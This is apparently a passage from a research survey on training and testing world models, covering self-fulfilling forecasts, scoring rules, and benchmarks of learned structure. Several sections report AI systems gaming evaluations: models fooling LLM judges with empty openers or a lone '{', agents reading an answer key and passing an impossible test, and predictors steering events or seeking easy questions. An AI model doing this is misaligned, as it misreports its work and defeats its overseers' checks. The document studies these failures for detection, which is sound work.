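*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the gap between the forecast and the true probability. If the expected penalty for a forecast q is (k/2)(q − 0.4)² at the first bank, the best forecast under the Brier score is 0.4 − 0.1/k. This is 30% for k = 1 and 39% for k = 10, and it stays below 40% however strict the audit is. Chan's solution is to give every forecast the same score, so that only the audit matters and 40% is best. But the auditor must already know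 something about the true probability. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Changing the training procedure avoids some of these difficulties. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training that repeatedly fits the forecast to the latest outcomes while treating those outcomes as fixed. At the first bank, a forecast that starts at 0% moves to 20%, 30% and 35%, and eventually settles at 40%. At the second bank, any start below 60% leads to 10%, and any start above it leads to 90%. The forecasts become honest, but what happens to the second bank depends on where training began.

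An ordinary calibration check would catch a forecaster who says 0% when bank runs happen 20% of the time, but not one who always says 90% at the second bank, because runs follow that forecast about 90% of the time. A designer could detect the forecast's influence by withholding some forecasts at random and comparing how often runs happen with and without one.

In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes discuss a proposal to train only on forecasts withheld from readers, so that readers' reactions never affect the training signal. This is slow and expensive, and it can fail if operators rephrase a withheld question and publish the answer. It can also fail if two companies use such systems to forecast the same prices. Each system forecasts as if nobody will see its own forecast but people will see the other's, so the pair can still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

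### Forecasts for each possible decision

A forecast can affect the event it predicts by changing people's decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no single forecast matches the risk that results from it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra care, and 90% of these patients then die. When forecasts affect events through decisions in this way, a designer can instead ask the system what would happen under each decision.

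Asking for one forecast of what happens with extra care and another of what happens without it removes that problem but creates a new incentive, because the forecasts determine which option is chosen, and only the forecast for that option can be checked against an outcome.

| Forecast risk without extra care | Forecast risk with extra care | Choice | Deaths | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
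| 90% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 95% | No extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

The predictor scores higher by giving a false forecast for extra care, because death is easier to predict than survival here and nobody tests the false forecast. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is general. With one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike guarantees that someone who always picks the option with the best forecast will get the best option.

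Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one by how much it beats the average of the others. The unit relies on the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both predictors say 95% for extra care. Either could instead report its true estimate of 20%. The unit would then provide the care, and that predictor would outscore the other. A predictor gains no advantage by steering the unit towards a more predictable option, because that makes the task easier for both.

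Hudson proved that every equilibrium of this contest leads to the best option, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this. The proof assumes all predictors know the true probabilities. Forecasts for rejected options can also remain wrong unless the decision-maker sometimes picks at random.

In a toy environment with eight actions, Hudson trained models directly on the effect their forecasts had on a simulated decision-maker. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum scoring prevented both problems.

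### Getting easier questions

A system's average score depends on how predictable the events are as well as on how well it forecasts them. Suppose the system that forecasts stops from the lamp also gains control of a heater. If it keeps the machine hot, stops rise from 50% of hours to 90%. By forecasting a 90% chance of a stop every hour, it then lowers its average Brier penalty from 0.148 to 0.09. This matches the score of the forecaster with a thermometer, although the system has learned nothing new. The agent in the dark room has a similar incentive.

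In Murphy's decomposition, resolution fell from 0.102 to zero, and the score improved only because the uncertainty term fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

A system that only answers questions can benefit in a similar way if its answers influence what people ask next. Suppose that for every forecast of a stop, someone also asks whether an unplugged lamp will stay dark. The extra questions add no penalty, so the average penalty falls from 0.148 to 0.074. Rubi and Johannes point out that the incentive depends on how the designer adds up scores. A system that maximises total accuracy does better with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total error does better with few questions or none.

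Neither incentive affects a myopic system, one that considers only the current question. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that ordinary training produces myopia, but they know of no way to verify it. Easy questions can also accumulate without any strategy, as replies to invalid actions did in RWML's unfiltered data.

The simplest remedy is a fixed set of questions that the system can't change or decline. On a fixed set of hours without the heater, always saying 90% would give an average penalty of 0.41. A score that rises on the system's own questions but stays flat on the fixed set is also a clear warning sign.

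A fixed set of questions can still omit important ones, such as what happens when someone unplugs the lamp. A designer can reward a second system, an adversary, for finding questions that the predictor answers badly. Using the predictor's raw penalty as the adversary's reward would recreate the noisy-TV problem, because the adversary could keep choosing questions about coin tosses.

A better reward for the adversary is the gap between the predictor's penalty and a reference forecaster's. If the reference has data on the results of unplugging the lamp, the adversary earns 0.102 for querying the lamp model about an unplugged lamp and nothing for querying about coins. The method depends on the reference having information that the predictor lacks.

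### Wording that fools the scorer

Rewarding predictions written in words requires a way to check whether they match what happened. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* compares RWML's usual reward with a reward based on the verdicts of a judge, a much larger language model given both the prediction and the real next state. The table gives the trained agents' success rates in percent.

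| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| RWML's usual reward | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Judge's verdict of right or wrong | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Judge's score between 0 and 1 | 3.6 | 33.7 |

The judge gave full marks to a prediction that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1". The real observation listed items including an apple, a potato and two knives. The prediction would be true of almost any visit to a countertop, so it contained no useful information.

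An embedding may barely change when one field in a structured reply from a software tool is wrong, so on τ² Bench the researchers scored these replies by word overlap. The result was 38.8, compared with 34.7 when they used embeddings alone. They also warn that a distance threshold above about 0.5 encourages generic descriptions.

As a check for reward exploitation, people graded predictions without knowing which model had made them. After RWML training, 76.2% of predictions on ALFWorld earned the reward, and people judged 67% correct. On τ² Bench, the figures were 73.8% and 61%. Before training, people had judged only 11% correct on ALFWorld and 13% on τ² Bench, so most of the improvement was real. The gap between reward and human judgement was somewhat wider after training, but people graded only 100 predictions per model on each benchmark, too few to establish that it grew.

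Other work shows more complete failures. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge consistently rewarded. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a self-improving agent's pass rate on one measure rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because a change with no real content matched the judge's phrasing. Some agents in the same work found the answer key to a set of contract-analysis tests and scored 100%, compared with 68.1% without access to it. They also passed a test that was impossible to pass honestly, which revealed the cheating.

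A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with a judge as its only source of reward. They studied 14 tricks, such as answering with a single "{". Before training, they calculated each trick's exposure, the number of times per training step that it should earn a reward:

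exposure = 256 × how often the model uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it

where 256 is the number of answers in each step. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that fools it 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers has an exposure of about 1.2.

The model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The first trick to take hold always had the highest exposure, but it was the trick the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs. Of two related judges, the model exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems and the one with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. In each of four further runs, the researchers blocked one trick and the model found another.

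The system used the trick only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and when the problem is hard, an answer that uses the trick may be the only one to earn a reward, so training strongly reinforces it. This is a concern for world models because a system most needs to learn from the situations it can't yet predict.

However, Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks in the model's earlier training data, usually in about a quarter of the examples. The model without planted tricks hardly ever used them and did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. The results are therefore better evidence of which available trick will win than of how often exploitation arises naturally.

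*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias and noise. Exploitation means that training increases the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. A designer can't detect this from the score alone, and so needs a second measure that training never rewards, such as human grading or exact comparison with outcomes. Impossible test cases and measuring exposure before training also help. For a simple event like a machine stopping, a designer can avoid the problem by asking for a probability and scoring it against the machine's record.

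### Whether training on past data prevents steering

Developers usually train predictors on records of events that the predictors could not have influenced. Researchers disagree about whether such a predictor might still try to steer events once people act on its forecasts.

Rubi and Johannes argue that training on past events can't distinguish a system that reports its honest estimate from one that picks whichever forecast has the best expected score, because both give the same answers. At the first bank, the honest system would settle on 40% and the other would publish 0%. Those who worry about this add that hard forecasting problems may select for general planning ability, which a system could later use to improve its score by influencing events.

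Hudson lists other ways steering could arise. A model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or economic competition might also favour the versions that perform best in use, a kind of selection that consequence invariance rules out.

The main counterargument is that honest reporting is simpler. Both systems must estimate the probabilities, but the one that seeks a high score must then work out what to report. Rubi and Johannes note that this extra step brings no benefit in training, which is some reason to expect honest reporting. Sceptics add that a system with a partly developed habit of steering would sometimes apply it to a training question. This would make its forecast worse, so training would weaken the habit.

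A system that could reliably tell training from real use would escape that correction. Sceptics reply that it would first have to develop this ability without making mistakes that lower its score. They also point out that fitting the training data is no evidence of steering in particular, since a system that produced nonsense after release would fit the data equally well.

Hudson's second experiment gives the sceptics limited support. It took models that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker and trained them with the decision treated as fixed, much as in training on past data. Manipulation decreased, but less than under zero-sum scoring with two differing forecasts. However, the experiment used small models in a toy environment, and the worry is about systems capable enough to recognise when their forecasts will affect events.

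Even an honest predictor that does not aim to influence events would affect the second bank. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate once published, so rewarding accuracy would not favor the one that saves the bank.

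## Testing whether the structure was learned

The lamp model and the heat model give the same forecasts while the lamp stays connected, so repeating the training questions can't show which one a system has learned. A tester has to ask a question that the training score did not cover and that a wrong model would answer incorrectly.

### The map behind the taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists that gave the origin and destination, followed by directions such as "east" and "north". They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The transformers saw only these lists, not the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

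By the usual measures, the transformers had learned the city's layout. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from a model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activations, identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Yet when the researchers drew the map implied by a model's routes, it had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They also added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

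A model can predict the next step well without knowing the rules. Suppose, for example, that the machine's log has only two kinds of entry, "run" and "stop", and the machine locks after its second stop, which ends the log. A deterministic finite automaton describes such rules as a set of states with fixed moves between them. Here the three states are no stops so far, one stop so far, and locked. Before the machine locks, the next entry can always be "run" or "stop", so checking only the next entry can't distinguish no stops from one. Checking the next two can, because "stop, run" can follow a log with no stops but not a log with one.

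The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this. In the smallest automaton for a set of rules, two sequences reach the same state if and only if they allow the same continuations. The logs "run, stop" and "stop, run" each contain one stop, so they allow the same continuations.

Vafa and colleagues built two metrics on this idea. In both, the model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The compression metric takes two sequences that reach the same state and scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. The distinction metric takes two sequences that reach different states. Its recall is the share of the true differences in continuations that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

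Suppose a model has learned that the machine locks after two stops in a row. It would allow "stop, run" after the log "stop, run" but not after "run, stop", so it would fail on compression. A model that always allows both entries would pass on compression but have a distinction recall of zero.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
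|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with distances varied at random | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks could distinguish different places, but half the time it treated the same place differently depending on the taxi's route there.

The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model's routes were still valid 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced, which fits its better scores on the metrics.

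Language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. Given two equivalent sets of clues, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible.

These metrics require a known set of deterministic rules. They would not distinguish the lamp model from the heat model, because both allow every sequence of lamp signals and stops. The two models differ only in how probable some sequences are after an intervention.

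A 2025 follow-up by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a model's inductive bias, which they defined as what it learns easily from a little new data. A transformer they trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' paths well. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have arrived at Newton's law, in which force falls with the square of distance. The formulas they found did not match Newton's law and varied between samples of solar systems. The transformer seems to have learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits, although the extra training may have failed to draw on something it had already learned.

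### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Errors that are rare in ordinary use can be common in situations an opponent seeks out. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on lists of moves, using six collections of games and four training objectives. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

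Each model then played Black against several opponents that made only legal moves. The strongest opponent always chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The table shows the share of 1,000 games in which each of two models trained to predict the next token made an illegal move.

| How the opponent chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Trained on human games, after 60 random opening moves |
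|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| The model's own favourite legal move | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% | 38–39% | 86.4% |

The model trained on human games looked fairly reliable when games began with openings from its training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspect it tended to steer play towards familiar positions, because it had learned good moves as well as legal ones. Random openings took it away from those positions and revealed many more errors.

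One illegal move proves that a model has not fully learned the rules, which an average over ordinary games can't prove. But when the opponent searches for weak points, the failure rate doesn't measure how much of the rules the model is missing, because the opponent needs to find only one weak point per game.

The experiment also shows that a probe can find accurate information that a model doesn't use, so a tester needs to examine the model's behavior as well. One opponent chose moves that made a probe misread the board. When the model trained on human games made an illegal move against this opponent, the move would have been legal on the probe's version of the board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the move was illegal on that board too, but the model still played it.

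### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues published WorldTest, a test based entirely on behaviour, in October 2025 and later revised it. It uses environment-level queries, which are questions whose answers depend on the environment's rules as a whole and not on one observed run. One example is whether the machine can ever stop while the lamp is dark.

A test begins with a description of the type of task to come, but not of the particular question. The system then explores the environment without any reward. It can reset the environment at any time, and it decides when to move on. The tester then picks a question and turns it into a challenge with a goal, usually by changing the environment. The score depends only on what the system does in this challenge. The tester does not need to read a causal graph or a written explanation, so people and different kinds of AI system can take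 the same test.

AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and games such as Nim. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. Each world has three tasks, making 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the system watches a run with part of the picture hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options. At the machine, the tester might hide whether the motor is running.
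- In change detection, one rule changes partway through a run, and the system has to say when. A late answer earns partial credit, and an answer more than one step early earns nothing.
- In planning, the system has to bring part of the grid to a target arrangement.

The change-detection task covers only changes that produce something impossible under the old rules. If someone rewired the lamp so that forcing it on raised the chance of a stop from 50% to 82%, no single hour would reveal the change, so the task could not include it.

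The researchers recruited 517 people and tested five models from 2025, each of which tried every problem once. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Masked-frame prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
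| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |

Humans scored 90.2% overall, compared with 39.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and did better than the five original models on all three types of task. But the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so it represents a good attempt by someone paying attention, not an average one.

Success on some of the planning tasks is weak evidence of an accurate model. An agent acting at random reached the goal 40% of the time when it had up to 1,000 steps, and every time in nine of the worlds. All five of the 2025 models scored below 40%, although they may have taken far fewer steps. Guessing would score about 17% on masked frames.

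A low score doesn't prove that a model is wrong either. The researchers gave a program the exact rules of every world, and it still did worse than people on all three types of task. Its planning search, for example, looked only ten steps ahead. AutumnBench therefore measures both how accurate a system's model is and how well the system uses it.

### How people and models explored

People explored more like experimenters than the models did. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up 12.5% of the distinct actions people tried, while the two together made up less than 7% for each of the five models. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the environment in 31 of the 43 worlds.

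After a reset, people also tended to repeat more of what they had just done than the models did, which lets an experimenter change one thing and see its effect. The overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and 0.19 to 0.36 for the models, where 1 means an exact repeat. People triggered 92.5% of the conditional rules in each world's program, while the models triggered between 69% and 83%. Four of the five models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules.

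Waiting matters because it shows what happens without any action. In one world, a blue cell moved by itself, but Claude 4 Sonnet wrote in its notes that the arrow keys it had been pressing moved the cell. The notes record no attempt to wait during exploration, though waiting would have exposed the mistake. In the test, the cell moved when no key had been pressed.

Warrier and colleagues found that models often noticed such contradictions but still used their original rules to make predictions, most commonly in masked-frame tasks. Someone who had learned the lamp model would make the same mistake if they saw the machine stop with the lamp unplugged and still forecast 18% for the next hour. The researchers caution that they observed an association between exploration and scores, and did not test whether more resets would improve a model's results.

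### What finishing a game shows

AutumnBench's published scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, because the models tested are now old and scores on a related benchmark have risen quickly. That benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. When it was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper that introduced the benchmark. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the common software through which it runs different models.

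*Schema* (2026) describes the games as 64 × 64 grids, with later levels that recombine the mechanics of earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for evaluation, and 55 private ones for competition. According to *VISTA* (2026), the score for a completed level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the upper-median number for people who completed the level on their first play. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

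Finishing a game efficiently is some evidence of an accurate model, especially when the levels combine rules in new ways. But the player needs to know only the rules that matter for winning, and the scoring formula discourages learning anything else. If a person takes 20 actions to finish a level, an agent that also takes 20 scores 100%. An agent that uses five more to find out what an unnecessary button does scores (20/25)², or 64%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a quadratic exploration penalty. Resets, which people relied on in AutumnBench, also count as actions (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

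*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defends counting every action on the grounds that the total covers both learning the rules and carrying out a plan. The total is therefore a reasonable measure of how efficiently an agent learns to win, but it doesn't show whether a poor result came from a wrong model or a bad plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the benchmark's release, lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities the games require. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning.

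The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The games' rules were the same, so the difference can't be a direct measure of what the model knew about them before it started playing.

### Testing prediction and action separately

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, tested world models without an agent. They trained four kinds of model on randomly collected runs, without rewards. Their own tasks involve simple physics, such as a swinging pendulum, and the geometry of a moving camera. The models received every variable needed to predict the next state, so hidden causes could not explain their errors. Each model was given ten true steps, then predicted the next 90 using the actions but no further observations. The table shows the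 average squared error, which can be compared only within a column.

| World model | Spinning object | Rolling object | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network from DreamerV3 | 341.6 | 0.026 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.08 | 0.014 | 545.7 |
| MoSim, which learns equations of motion | 0.632 | 0.0035 | 2,683.9 |
| Diffusion model | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 332.8 |

MoSim was the most accurate on the spinning object but the worst on the video game Pong, where movement changes abruptly. Its errors also grew exponentially as the researchers extended the predictions, so a short prediction can miss faults that would show up in a longer one. But even a long prediction tests only the rules that apply during it, and it can get easier with time. Errors on the spinning object eventually fell, probably because the object had stopped moving.

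The actions in the physics tasks are forces on an object, so these tests involve interventions. But they are close to the training task, because the models were also trained to predict states from actions. Changing settings such as the range of starting speeds, which the benchmark allows, would be a harder test of whether a model had learned the laws of motion.

*Dual Exam* (October 2026) tests agents and world models separately because their failures are hard to diagnose when they are tested together. In a pilot study, GPT-5.6 Sol chose actions and the video generator Seedance 2.5 produced the scene that followed each one. The pair completed none of 150 tasks. In one task, the agent had to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack. Both models failed, because the video generator replaced the backpack with a smaller blue pouch in later scenes and the agent kept packing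 without responding to the change.

In the main tests, agents act in reference environments that respond in a fixed way, while world models receive fixed sequences of actions and must produce the results. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agent score, 31.3 out of 100 on 1,088 items. Among world models tested on all 400 cases, the image generator GPT-Image-2 scored highest, at 21.7. These scores come from different tasks and can't be compared. Some world models preserved the required number of objects but changed unrelated details of the scene, which is why the scoring checks what should stay the same as well as what should change. *Dual Exam* leaves open whether the separate scores predict how well an agent and a world model would work together.

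### A procedure for a tester

A tester who wants to know whether an epistemic objective worked can combine the most useful parts of these methods:

1. Before training, set aside some interventions. Keep their results out of the training data and out of decisions about which version of the system to keep.
2. After training, ask for the probability of each outcome under those interventions. Carry them out and score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, checking resolution as well as calibration.
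3. Change one rule and tell the system about the change. Check that it revises the predictions that depend on the rule and leaves the others alone.
4. Ask for forecasts, plans and explanations of past events, and let an adversary search for questions that the system gets wrong. In a simulation with a known causal graph, a graph distance can help to locate the error.
5. Give the same tests to a copy trained on task reward alone, with the same starting weights, amount of training and experimental results.

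In the machine example, the tester could hold out the case where the lamp is unplugged, which would separate the lamp model from the heat model. A change of rule may not separate them by itself. If the tester adds a relay that stops the machine whenever the lamp is lit, both models predict stops in 59% of hours, because the lamp is on in half of all hours and the machine stops in 18% of the rest anyway (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18). They disagree again if someone then forces the lamp off. Asking for a plan to reduce stops would also help, because only a system that knows about heat has a reason to suggest cooling the machine.

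Comparing the system with the copy trained on task reward shows whether the accuracy term made a difference. If both pass, the tasks may have been varied enough to require an accurate model, as the theorem about general agents suggests. If only the system with the accuracy term passes, the term probably helped, provided the result holds over several training runs.

None of these works trained a system on its full test. SmallWorlds comes close because its models learn to predict states and its score measures errors in predicted states. A designer could turn the other tests into rewards, but would then need new questions to check what the system had learned.

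Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess models more directly on the rules. One objective trained the model to assign equal probability to every legal move instead of predicting the next move in a game, and another added a probe that had to recover the board. The probe made almost no difference. For models trained on 10 million random games, the first objective raised the share of games against a random opponent that included an illegal move from 67.3% to 87.4%. Balogh and Jelasity still consider this objective helpful for models trained on random games, because the totals include very long games, and many of the models became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.
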